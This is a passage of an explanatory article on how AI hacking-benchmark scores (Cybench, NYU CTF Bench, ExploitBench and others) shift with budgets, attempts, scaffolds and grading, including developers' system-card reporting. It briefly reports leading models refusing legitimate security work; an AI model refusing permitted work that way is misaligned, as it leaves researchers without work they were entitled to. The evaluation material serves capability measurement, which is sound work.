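Cybench's website describes the subtask score as the average across challenges of the percentage of questions answered correctly in each, but the figures in the table match the percentage of all 171 questions answered correctly. The second method gives more weight to challenges with more questions.

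Later evaluators kept the challenges but changed almost all the other settings. Kassianik and colleagues used 39 of the challenges, allowed three submissions per attempt and averaged the results of three runs. Meta used all 40 and reported pass@10, with scores from 17.5% to 27.5%. In *CT0*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) went back to the 171 subtasks, with one attempt and five steps, because partial progress separates small models better than captured flags do.

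In that test, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the best models of late 2026, scored 29.2%. Two years earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 43.9% on the same subtasks, also with five steps for each. Refusals or the scaffold are better explanations for the lower score than a decline in the hacking ability of Anthropic's models, which is very unlikely. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company makes competing models, complains that leading models often refuse security work, and he attributes another model's low score partly to how the scaffold parsed its answers.

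### A fuller terminal helped one model and hurt another

For their comparison of four scaffolds, Zhang and colleagues used the two models with the highest unguided scores. The unguided results, each the best of three attempts, were:

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Action only | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Pseudoterminal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 15.0% |

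In the standard scaffold, the agent sends a command and waits for it to finish. With a pseudoterminal, the agent sends keystrokes to a session that stays open, so it can respond to a program's prompts or interrupt a command that takes too long.

According to the logs, the two models reacted differently because only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably pressed Enter, which an agent does in a pseudoterminal by adding a special character. Without that character, the command does not run. GPT-4o often left it out, got no output and treated the terminal as broken. In one run it needed eight more steps, over half of the 15 allowed, to send the character, and then left it out again.

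The logs are better evidence than the scores here, because Claude's gain of 2.5 points amounts to one challenge and GPT-4o's loss to three. With guidance, the pseudoterminal raised Claude's score by more, from 17.5% to 27.5%, and helped it solve a challenge with a first solve time of more than two hours, while GPT-4o's score fell from 22.5% to 20.0%.

These results can't be compared with the main ones without an adjustment for the number of attempts. In the same scaffold, GPT-4o scored 12.5% with one attempt and 17.5% with the best of three. Comparing its 12.5% with Claude's 20.0% in the pseudoterminal would mix the effects of the model, the scaffold and two extra attempts.

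### Partial credit without hints

Subtasks allow partial credit, but they also change the test, because each question tells the agent what to look for. Al-Kaswan and colleagues avoided this by giving the agent no such questions and grading its log afterwards. They took ten fairly easy challenges from an online platform and used other people's published solutions to divide each into checkpoints, such as identifying a service or gaining a first foothold on the machine. They ran ten models three times on every challenge and scored the share of checkpoints completed.

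The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged 35%. The next four were between 20% and 22%, and the weakest scored 5%. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded models above a certain price, so 35% was not the limit of what AI could do at the time.

In preliminary tests, no agent had captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so ranking the agents by solve rate would have been impossible because they would all have scored zero. Partial credit distinguished between the models and showed where they failed. Agents did better on challenges that followed a familiar pattern and worse on those that required unusual discoveries or keeping track of many findings.

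Checkpoints are harder to grade than flags because they require judgement. Four human raters labelled 60 logs and agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Al-Kaswan and colleagues then had one language model summarise each log and another mark the checkpoints. The best pair of models reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters. When one particular model wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model marked the checkpoints, probably because the summaries left out the evidence. Scores from an automatic grader can therefore be trusted only if the grader has been shown to agree with human raters.

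Checkpoints also follow a known solution. An agent that finds a different route may get no credit unless someone has written checkpoints for that route, although Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such cases in the logs they read. Each checkpoint counts equally, however hard it is, so an agent that does the early reconnaissance on every challenge and then stops can score the same as one that nearly finishes a few challenges and gets nowhere on the rest.

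Partial credit can't show that an agent could finish a task alone. Meta tested its four models on ten Hack The Box machines, each divided into steps. When an agent failed a step, the evaluators gave it the result and let it try the next one. The models completed 41% to 54% of the steps on average, but none fully broke into any machine. Suppose a machine takes six steps, and an agent has an even chance at each if it has the results of the earlier ones. With that help, it will complete half the steps on average, but if the steps are independent, it will complete all six alone only once in 64 tries on average.

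### InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench

Two other public benchmarks often appear beside Cybench, and both are easier on the whole.

| Benchmark | Source | Challenges | Level | Human solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | PicoCTF, run by Carnegie Mellon University | 100 | High school | 3.5 minutes on average for its authors |
| NYU CTF Bench | CSAW, run by New York University students, 2017–2023 | 200 | University | 2 minutes to 6 hours, as Peters estimated for 50 of them |
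| Cybench | Four competitions, 2022–2024 | 40 | Professional | 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes for the first team |

The last column mixes three kinds of measurement, so it gives only a rough idea of relative difficulty. In a direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged a challenge with the highest difficulty rating in NYU CTF Bench to be similar to a Cybench challenge with a first solve time of 45 minutes.

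An early score of 40% on InterCode-CTF was far below what AI could do. Petrov and Volkov, with two colleagues, reached 92% after five weeks of work on the agent. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the best agent in the original NYU CTF Bench tests solved only 5% of the challenges. The paper also found that eight of the 200 challenges would no longer start, so a score calculated out of 200 can't exceed 96%.

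Each of these two benchmarks draws on a single competition, so it contains few recent challenges, and a model may have seen solutions to the older ones in training. Zhang and colleagues point to a possible sign of this in the NYU results. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended.

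## EnIGMA and the three-dollar limit per attempt

Cybench limited steps, but many academic studies of CTF agents limit money instead, usually to $3 per attempt. This limit goes back at least to EnIGMA, an agent that Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Researchers were still using the $3 limit in August 2026. Models and prices changed in between, so two scores obtained under it can reflect very different amounts of work.

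### EnIGMA's protocol and results

EnIGMA gives a language model interactive security tools and uses a language model to summarise long command outputs. The summaries affect the budget because the agent's history is sent to the model again, and charged for, at every step. An attempt ended once its calls to the models had cost $3.

Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *D-CIPHER*, reprint EnIGMA's results on three benchmarks. The third is a set of 50 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges from Hack The Box. The dollar figures are the average cost of a solved challenge:

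| Model | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | Hack The Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% ($0.35) | 20.0% ($0.91) | 26.0% ($0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 9.5% ($0.62) | 12.5% ($0.61) | 16.3% ($1.71) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% ($0.79) | 17.5% ($1.60) | 18.4% ($1.35) |

These were the best published results at the time. Successful attempts used on average only 12% to 57% of the $3 limit. We can't tell from these averages what a higher limit would have achieved, because an attempt that needed $4 to find the flag would have counted as a failure and been excluded.

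### Did the limit hold agents back?

Agents that repair software already had spending limits. *SWE-agent* (2024) set a limit of $4 per task and found that successful attempts tended to finish sooner than failed ones. With GPT-4 Turbo, the median successful attempt cost $1.21, while failed attempts cost $2.52 on average, even excluding those that reached the limit. The 69% of attempts that finished within the budget included 93% of the successes. The paper concluded that a larger budget probably wouldn't help much.

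That was a reasonable guess about the models of 2024, but the evidence for it is indirect, because an attempt that stops at the limit doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

D-CIPHER, a team of cooperating agents with a shared budget of $3, showed a similar pattern on NYU CTF Bench, with successful attempts taking fewer steps than failed ones. Udeshi and colleagues offer two explanations. The agents may solve only the easier challenges, which need fewer steps, or they may succeed only if they find the right path early. A higher limit might help with harder challenges in the first case, but in the second the money would be better spent on a new attempt.

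The limit also affected some models more than others. D-CIPHER's attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often ended because the budget ran out, while those with other models most often ended because the agent gave up, in which case a larger budget doesn't help.

Lee and colleagues later ran tests on the same benchmark, again with a limit of about $3 per attempt. Of 3,024 attempts, 1,296 ended at the cost limit, including 58% of the EnIGMA agent's failures.

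*TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that write and update software tests, gave agents $3 per task and then recalculated the scores as if every task that cost more than $1 had failed. On writing new tests, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 70.6% to 44.2% in one scaffold and from 59.5% to 18.8% in another. Agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less. The choice of limit can therefore favour one model or scaffold over another, although the recalculation is somewhat harsh, since an agent designed for a $1 limit might have spent less.

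### The same figure in 2026

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied how six models obtained their flags, using the same $3 limit per attempt as EnIGMA. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all far more capable than those in the EnIGMA tests. The paper's only stated reason for the limit is that earlier security evaluations had used it.

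The agents ran in D-CIPHER on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. On the Hack The Box set, the median model recovered a flag in 87% of its attempts. On Cybench, it did so in only 36%, although other evaluators have found that the strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all of that benchmark. The cap is one possible reason for the low figure, but Milner and colleagues don't report how many attempts reached it. Technical faults are another possible reason. In one Cybench attempt they describe, the agent could not connect to the challenge's server.

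### What three dollars buys

A money limit is a token limit that gives each kind of token a different weight. The provider sets the weights through its prices, and an attempt can continue as long as

new input × price + cached input × price + output × price ≤ $3

where each price is the one for that kind of token.

In early December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page announcing the company's strongest public model, a million tokens cost $8 for new input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50 for input and output. Anthropic's price list gives $0.25 for cached input on Fable 5.1 and $0.20 on Claude Opus 5.5. The Opus figure is 5% of that model's normal input price, which must therefore be $4. If an agent spent the whole $3 on one kind of input, it could read this many tokens:

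| Model | New input only | Cached input only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 375,000 | 15 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 750,000 | 15 million |

Opus 5.5 can read twice as much as Fable 5.2 if none of the input comes from the cache, and the same amount if all of it does. A real attempt falls in between, and the budget also has to cover output.

The imaginary agent from earlier keeps its full history and adds 1,000 tokens per step, half of them output. With Fable 5.2, $3 pays for 25 steps without caching and 79 with it, including the 25% surcharge that Anthropic adds for storing text. At Fable 5.1's prices, the same agent would get 22 steps without caching and 66 with it. Caching makes the attempt about three times as long, and with caching, the price cut adds another fifth. Both could raise the model's score without making it any better at security.

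### The case for and against a money limit

The main argument for the limit is that it reflects what a user pays. Lee and colleagues chose about $3 to control their own costs and to match commercial use. The limit also lets evaluators calculate the maximum cost of a test. Running six models once on each of 240 challenges costs at most about $4,300, plus a possible small overrun because the software usually checks the total only after each call.

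A dollar limit can also cover a system that combines several models. Udeshi and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to plan and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku to carry out the plan. The solve rate on NYU CTF Bench fell from 19.0% to 13.0%, and the average cost of a solved challenge fell from $0.52 to $0.33. A plain token limit would have counted Haiku's tokens the same as Sonnet's and would not have reflected the saving. Even between single models, token counts are not strictly comparable, because each model family splits text into tokens differently.

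Udeshi and colleagues also treat price as a sign of the computing power a model needs. This is only roughly true, since companies also set prices for business reasons. Anthropic normally charges 10% of the input price for cached text, but 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Fable 5.1.

The main argument against the limit is that nobody can reproduce a score after prices change. Repeating a test a year later with the same model, scaffold and challenges may give a higher score just because $3 now buys more steps. Open-weight models have no single price even at one time, because several companies host them and charge different amounts. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the lowest price listed on a marketplace to compare models by cost.

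For their main tests, Zhuo and colleagues adapted EnIGMA and replaced its $3 limit with 40 steps, so that a model's price would not affect how long it could work. *Capture the Flags* used a limit of 200,000 tokens, well above what models typically needed to solve the original challenges. Neither limit depends on price, but the two are not equivalent. If every token counted, the agent in the example above would use up 200,000 tokens in 20 steps, half the number allowed by the 40-step limit.

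An evaluator could make the money limit reproducible by calculating costs from the price list of a fixed date. But the limit would then gradually stop reflecting what users pay, which was the main reason for having it. Current prices are right for estimating what an attacker can do with a given sum, because falling prices let the attacker do more with $3. For comparing the hacking ability of different models, it makes more sense to record the tokens and report the cost separately.

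### Other settings: the CTFTiny study

The budget is not the only setting that can change a score. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, varied three settings of the models inside D-CIPHER:

- temperature, or randomness, at six values from 0 to 1
- top-p, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, at eight values from 0.25 to 1
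- the maximum length of each response, at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens

Running all these combinations on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench would have been expensive, so Shao and colleagues selected 50 challenges for a smaller set called CTFTiny. They judged difficulty by how many of 12 earlier agent setups had solved each challenge, and avoided challenges that were trivial or close to impossible. Scores on CTFTiny are therefore not comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

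With the default settings, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 of the 50 challenges at an average cost of $1.16. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 at an average of $0.26, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 at an average of $0.77. The paper tested seven models with the default settings but varied the settings only for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

The paper reports that Claude did best at a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, with 38 solves at each setting. GPT-4.1 did best at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, with 21 solves at each, and at a limit of 4,096 tokens, with 20. The paper concludes that a medium response length works best, because longer responses may distract the model.

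The detailed results don't support this conclusion. A longer version of the paper, which Shao and colleagues posted in 2025, gives success rates for each category of challenge, and these can be converted into numbers of solves:

| Maximum response length | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 20 | 10 |
| 4,096 tokens | 28 | 20 |
| 8,192 tokens | 38 | 18 |

By this count, Claude did best with the longest responses, and GPT-4.1 did about equally well at 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The figures for temperature don't match either. In them, Claude has 33 solves at 1.0 instead of 38, and also 33 at almost zero.

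The paper reports three different results for Claude with what should be the same default settings: 38, 33 and 28 solves. Wrong labels and chance may each explain some of the difference. For an agent that solves about two-thirds of 50 challenges, the standard error of a single run is more than three challenges. Most of the differences between temperatures are no larger than that, so the study is weak evidence for any particular temperature or top-p. The drop at 2,048 tokens is larger and appears for both models, which suggests that very short responses reduce agents' performance.

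Longer responses also use up a spending limit faster, because output tokens cost the most. At Fable 5.2's prices, a response of 8,192 tokens costs about $0.33, so nine of them would use nearly all of a $3 budget, before counting input. The same budget would cover 36 responses of 2,048 tokens. Raising the maximum response length without raising the spending limit may therefore give the agent fewer steps.

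The other part of the study is CTFJudge, which uses a language model to give partial credit. It summarises the agent's log and an expert's written solution, compares the two, and scores the agent on six qualities, such as how well it understood the weakness and how efficiently it worked. The average of the six is the CTF Competency Index. Ranking agents by this index can give a different order from ranking them by flags captured. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average score than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it solved 24 challenges and Flash solved 32. In one attempt, an agent failed to get the flag because its environment blocked the last step, but it still scored 0.75 out of 1 on every quality.

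Shao and colleagues take the Gemini result as a sign that Pro reasons in a more structured way. But the judge compares each log with a single solution written by an expert, so the result could also mean that Flash found different solutions. Shao and colleagues do not report checking the judge against human raters, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues did with their automatic grader, so it is hard to say which explanation is right.

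## What OpenAI and Anthropic report in their system cards

Academic studies usually state how long an agent could work on each challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic publish less about the limits on each attempt, though they run far more attempts per challenge. They report their CTF results in system cards and use them in decisions about safeguards and release. OpenAI used private challenges and reported pass@12, while Anthropic relied mostly on Cybench and reported both pass@1 and the result of 30 attempts. Both companies have since dropped these tests because their newest models solve nearly all the challenges.

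### OpenAI: pass@12 on private challenges

OpenAI's cards for the GPT-5 family give CTF scores as pass@12 over 16 attempts, as Mayoral-Vilches notes. A challenge that the agent solves once in 16 attempts therefore counts as three-quarters solved. On this measure, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, with GPT-5-Codex at 50% in between. Each of these scores fits a very wide range of single-attempt success rates:

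| Model | pass@12 | Lowest possible pass@1 | Highest possible pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 2% | 27% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 76% | 7% | 76% |

The last two columns are calculated from the pass@k formula, not reported by OpenAI. The highest value applies to an agent that always solves some challenges and never solves the others. The lowest applies to an agent whose successes are spread over as many challenges as possible. For example, GPT-5 would score 27% if it solved 36% of the challenges exactly once in 16 attempts and never solved the rest, since 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27. Its pass@1 would then be 0.36/16, or just over 2%.

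A single attempt by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was almost certainly more likely to succeed than one by GPT-5. But because the ranges overlap, a reader can't prove this from the scores alone or work out how large the difference was.

The newer model could also work for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes it as the company's first model trained to use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a run with a summary so that the agent can continue past its context limit. It can work on one task over millions of tokens. An agent without compaction has to stop, or lose track of its earlier work, when its context is full. Unless the evaluator caps tokens well below the context limit, the newer agent gets a longer attempt at the same challenge. Some of the rise from 50% to 76% may therefore come from longer attempts, which are useful to users, rather than from greater skill at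 each step.

The name of the test changed as well. In December 2025, OpenAI listed it as "Capture the Flag (CTF) Challenges" in the card for GPT-5.2 and as "Capture-the-Flag (Professional)" in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex. By September 2026 the name was "Capture the Flag (Internal)". The word "Professional" suggests a single level of difficulty, and a score on hard challenges alone would normally be lower than a score on a mixture. Anyone comparing scores across cards therefore needs to check that they refer to the same challenges. The model versions may differ too. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions and differ from those it published at launch.

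OpenAI used the CTF set to judge whether a model had reached the "High" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to capabilities. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents that model, released in March, as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for the High level. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra reached the next level, "Critical". By then, a test for the High level was of little use, even if a few of its challenges were still unsolved.

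### Anthropic: 30 attempts per challenge

Anthropic's protocol is easier to follow because most of its challenges are public. In the tests described in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the agent used Kali Linux with standard security software, a code editor and a tool for running several terminal sessions at once. Anthropic watched for refusals and found that they did not lower the scores. It reported success at pass@30. The cyber section gives no limit on steps, tokens or time. The cyber section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the same setup and also gives no limits.

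With 30 attempts, pass@30 is just a count of the challenges that the agent solved at least once. By this count, Opus 4.6 had the following results, which include Cybench challenges and others that Anthropic developed with partners:

| Category | Challenges in the description | Solved, out of those in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 15 | 13 of 13 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 16 of 18 |
| Binary exploitation | 9 | 5 of 7 |
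| Reverse engineering | 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Network | 4 | 5 of 5 |

The challenge counts in the descriptions column add up to 58, but those in the results column add up to 49. The difference has little effect on the conclusion about Opus 4.6, which solved 45 of the 49, but it would matter to anyone comparing the total with another model's. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on every Cybench challenge it tried, so the four unsolved challenges must have come from outside Cybench.

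Anthropic rates the difficulty of challenges with SOLVE, a system developed by Irregular. The ratings run from 0 to 10 and come with rough time estimates, such as under an hour and a half for an easy challenge and more than four hours for a hard one. The estimates are for one person working alone, so they aren't comparable to Cybench's first solve times, which come from the fastest team.

For Cybench, Anthropic also reports pass@1, averaged over all attempts. In these cards, it has never reported a result on all 40 challenges. It ran 39 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Opus 4.6, and gave "infrastructural and timing constraints" as the reason for leaving out the rest. For Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that it offered only to selected partners, Anthropic ran 35, again for infrastructural reasons. It did not name the omitted challenges in any of the three cards.

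A model's score on all 40 challenges would be lowest if it always failed the missing ones and highest if it always solved them. That gives a range of 80% to 82.5% for Opus 4.5, which scored 82% on 39 challenges; 86% to 93.5% for Opus 4.6, which scored 93% on 37; and 87.5% to 100% for Mythos Preview, which scored 100% on 35. The low ends are unlikely, since Anthropic left the challenges out for technical reasons and not because they were hard. However, challenges that need complicated infrastructure could well be harder than average.

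### Three scores for Claude Opus 4.5

Each card also gives new figures for older models, and these don't match the earlier ones:

| Card | Challenges | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39 | 60% | 82% | | | |
| February 2026 | 37 | 60% | 79% | | 93% | |
| April 2026 | 35 | | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

All the percentages are pass@1. Each is an average over 30 attempts per challenge, except the one for Mythos Preview, which had ten.

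Opus 4.5 has three different scores, although the model stayed the same. Part of the difference comes from the choice of challenges. Removing two challenges that Opus 4.5 always solved would have lowered its score from 82% to 81%. The other two points must have another cause, such as chance in a new set of attempts or a small change in the setup.

The choice of challenges cannot fully explain the rise from 79% to 89%. Removing two challenges that the model never solved would have raised 79% only to about 83.5%. Anthropic gives the main reason under the April chart, where it says it discovered grading errors that had marked successful submissions as wrong. These errors seem to have lowered Opus 4.5's score by at least five points.

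These corrections change the apparent trend. The scores from each model's own card are 82%, 93% and 100%, which looks like steady progress over five months. In the April figures, the same three models score 89%, 100% and 100%. By that count, Mythos Preview was no better than Opus 4.6 on Cybench, and the apparent seven-point gain came from the grading and the smaller set.

The reduction from 30 attempts to ten matters less because Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its attempts. Its average failure rate on these 35 challenges is therefore very probably below 1%. Ten attempts would be too few to calculate pass@30 for a weaker model, but a model that succeeds in every attempt scores 100% for every k.

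### Pass@1 or pass@30?

Secondary sources disagree about which metric Opus 4.6's score of about 100% uses. The website AI World labels it pass@30 and adds that Mythos Preview later reached 100% on the first attempt. Other summaries give 100% as Opus 4.6's pass@1.

In the February card, Anthropic reports a pass@1 of 93% and 100% success "with 30 trials", so the 100% is pass@30. In the April card, after the corrections and on two fewer challenges, Opus 4.6 has a pass@1 of 100%. A page that gives the 100% figure without the date and the measure therefore can't be checked against either card.

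The wording makes it easy to confuse two measures. In February, 100% with 30 trials meant that Opus 4.6 solved every challenge at least once in 30 attempts. In April, Anthropic again ran 30 trials of Opus 4.6 but averaged them to calculate pass@1. The phrase "100%, 30 trials" is accurate when copied from either card, but it doesn't show which measure was used.

Grading errors also affect pass@1 and pass@30 differently. If the grader wrongly rejects one correct flag in ten, an agent that always succeeds scores 90% on pass@1 but still 100% on pass@30, because one accepted flag is enough. This may be why Opus 4.6 already had a perfect pass@30 in February while its pass@1 still needed correcting.

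### Why developers report high estimates

In a post on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic argues that repeated attempts represent a motivated attacker or defender working on a particular problem better than a single attempt does. It adds that even models several generations older achieved impressive results with repeated attempts. This finding is uncomfortable for a developer because people could already use those models when the company learned how much they could do.

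Anthropic also tests more than one snapshot of a model, meaning a version saved during training. Some snapshots have had safety training and others, known as "helpful-only", have not. Snapshots also differ in their strengths. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic included the scores of every snapshot in its assessment, which it calls a conservative approach. It states that many of its test results for dangerous capabilities come from the highest-scoring snapshot.

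"Conservative" here means cautious about risk. If one snapshot can carry out an attack, further training or a clever user might bring out the same ability in the released model. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high by chance. If five snapshots were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the best score would be about 1.2 points too high on average. That error matters little in a safety assessment, but it makes the score less suitable for a ranking, since a company that tests more snapshots will tend to get a higher score.

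In the Astra card, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do, because it could do more with longer attempts, more training or a different scaffold. Mayoral-Vilches calls the scores in system cards upper bounds, but the two descriptions are compatible. Pass@12 is an upper bound on what the same agent would achieve in one attempt with the same limits, and a lower bound on what the model could achieve for someone with a better scaffold and more money.

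In discussing its network challenges, Anthropic notes that success after many attempts may be of little direct use to novices, who need an agent that can do everything on its own. Experts can use a less reliable agent because they can spot the useful attempts and take over from there. This is a reason to report pass@1 alongside pass@30, as Anthropic did for Cybench but not for its other challenges.

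### The objection to missing budgets

Mayoral-Vilches accepts developers' scores as legitimate upper bounds for decisions about risk, but objects that nobody else can reconstruct them and that the system cards omit the token and step limits, the scaffold and the sampling settings. An agent's success rises with the number of attempts, the steps in each and the tokens it may use for reasoning, so he writes that a Cybench score reported without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". He concludes that a best-of-k score with extended reasoning can't be plotted on the same axis as a pass@1 score under a fixed budget.

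Meta's report on its own models gives both a pass@10 score and a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. Anthropic's cards don't give such a limit for Opus 4.6, so a reader can't tell whether it reached 93% in 30 steps or 3,000, or how much an attacker would have to pay for the same result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% in 2024 with only 15 steps, so the reader also can't tell how much of the rise since then came from better models.

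Other parts of the complaint are overstated. Anthropic's cards describe the agent's tools and operating system, which are at least part of the scaffold. Mayoral-Vilches also writes that Anthropic reports Cybench with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. But for Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it turned this mode off and left the other sampling settings at their defaults, although it gave the model a tool for writing down thoughts between actions. The objection to best-of-k scores applies to OpenAI's pass@12 and Anthropic's pass@30 counts, but not to Anthropic's main Cybench figures, the series from 82% to 100%, which are pass@1 averages. The main problem with that series is that the budget is missing.

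Mayoral-Vilches publishes his settings in much more detail, including a token budget of 200,000 for input and 32,000 for output. His subtask score of 29.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 still isn't comparable to the 93% or 100% that Anthropic's cards give for the older Opus 4.6.

He argues that for a single model, the gap between the two kinds of score is exactly the effect of extra computation. That would be true only if nothing else differed. His score, however, counts short guided questions, while Anthropic's counts whole challenges. He also used the commercial service, where safeguards may block security work, whereas Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company turned off its production safeguards for its tests. An outsider who knew Anthropic's exact budget would still struggle to reproduce its scores without the same access.

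The two also treat missing challenges differently. Mayoral-Vilches ran Opus 5.5 on 38 of the 40 challenges but divided its 50 correct answers by all 171 questions, which in effect counts the questions from the two missing challenges as failures. Anthropic leaves missing challenges out of the calculation. His choice lowers Opus 5.5's score by perhaps two points, too little to change his conclusion, but it shows that even a carefully documented score needs a note explaining its denominator.

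### Saturation depends on the settings

After the February results, Anthropic declared Cybench saturated. In April, it added that the benchmark no longer gave enough information about the strongest models, and said it was considering whether to keep reporting any CTF results. OpenAI retired its internal CTF set for the same reason in September.

A benchmark can saturate at one setting and still separate models at another. An agent that solved each challenge in only two of 16 attempts would come close to the maximum on pass@12 while failing most of its single attempts. OpenAI's set may therefore still have been useful for measuring reliability. Mayoral-Vilches found something similar with Cybench. With three attempts of hundreds of interactions each, the strongest models were solving more than 80% of the 33 challenges he used. When he switched to subtasks with five steps each, scores ranged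 from about 5% to 56%.

A tighter budget restores differences between models, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs harder challenges. Relying on a saturated benchmark can mislead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined why people disagreed about how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared with Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were close to the maximum, which hid a large difference in the models' ability to exploit software flaws. Some of the confusion also arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and the much stronger one that partners received in April.

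### What replaced the older tests

The newer tests mostly use flaws in real software instead of puzzles that somebody wrote for a competition. The July card for Claude Opus 5 contains no Cybench score. It reports five tests:

- ExploitBench, which measures how far an agent can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser
- ExploitGym, with 869 known flaws in open-source programs, the same JavaScript program and the Linux operating system
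- OSS-Fuzz, in which the agent has to find flaws in open-source projects without hints
- Firefox 147, on flaws in an older version of that browser
- CyScenarioBench, a private set of simulated attacks with many stages, developed by Irregular

These replacements also saturate quickly. In April, Anthropic recommended CyberGym as a better reflection of a model's ability than Cybench, and Mythos Preview scored 83% on it. By July, Anthropic had also dropped CyberGym, which it considered saturated.

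OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and also results that Irregular obtained on CyScenarioBench. Two companies reporting on the same public benchmarks should make comparison easier, but they chose different settings:

| Benchmark | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Combines the progress from five attempts: 100% | Combines three attempts chosen at random from five, with at most 300 steps each: 70% |
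| ExploitGym | Limits tokens but not time | Limits time, to two hours or six |
| CyScenarioBench | Ten challenges, average success 59% | Nine challenges, average success 33.7% |

On ExploitBench, the difference in attempts probably explains only a little of the gap. The benchmark divides progress on each flaw into 16 stages. Opus 5 averaged 10.14 stages per attempt, or 63%, and combining three attempts raised this to 70%. Two more attempts would be unlikely to add another 30 points. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score is too high because the model may have learned about these old flaws in training. OpenAI has also built a second version of the benchmark with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends.

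Anthropic's ExploitBench runs also show that a budget has no effect if the agent doesn't use it. In half of the runs, the scaffold prompted Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped before 300 steps without fully succeeding. This raised the average from 9.62 stages to 10.14. Reporting only the 300-step limit would omit a setting that affected the score.

For ExploitGym, OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of output tokens, while Anthropic reports it at two time limits. Readers can't put both sets of results on one chart without knowing how many tokens each model produces in an hour. To succeed at a task, an agent must obtain a flag, which the environment generates afresh for each attempt, and an AI judge must confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's tests, each model judged its own attempts, so any bias in the judging could differ from one model to the next.

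On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Only the average can be compared with Anthropic's figure, and only roughly, because the two challenge sets differ by at least one challenge.

OpenAI also added SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering with 262 compiled programs. Astra scored 99.2% at pass@4, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes pass@4 as the maximum accuracy that any of four independent trials achieved. That could mean either the ordinary pass@4 or the accuracy of the best of four complete runs, which is usually lower. The 262 programs are also variants of only 19 originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 262 unrelated programs would.

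The closest thing to a traditional CTF in the Astra card is Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 challenges in which the agent must recover protected flags. All but one involve previously unknown flaws, so a model can't have read about them in training. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. With so few challenges, the 95% Wilson interval for Astra's score of 45.5% runs from about 27% to 65%. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't give the number of attempts per challenge, so it doesn't show whether the ten solves are a pass@1 result or the best of several tries.

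## The joint government exercise: changing one setting at a time

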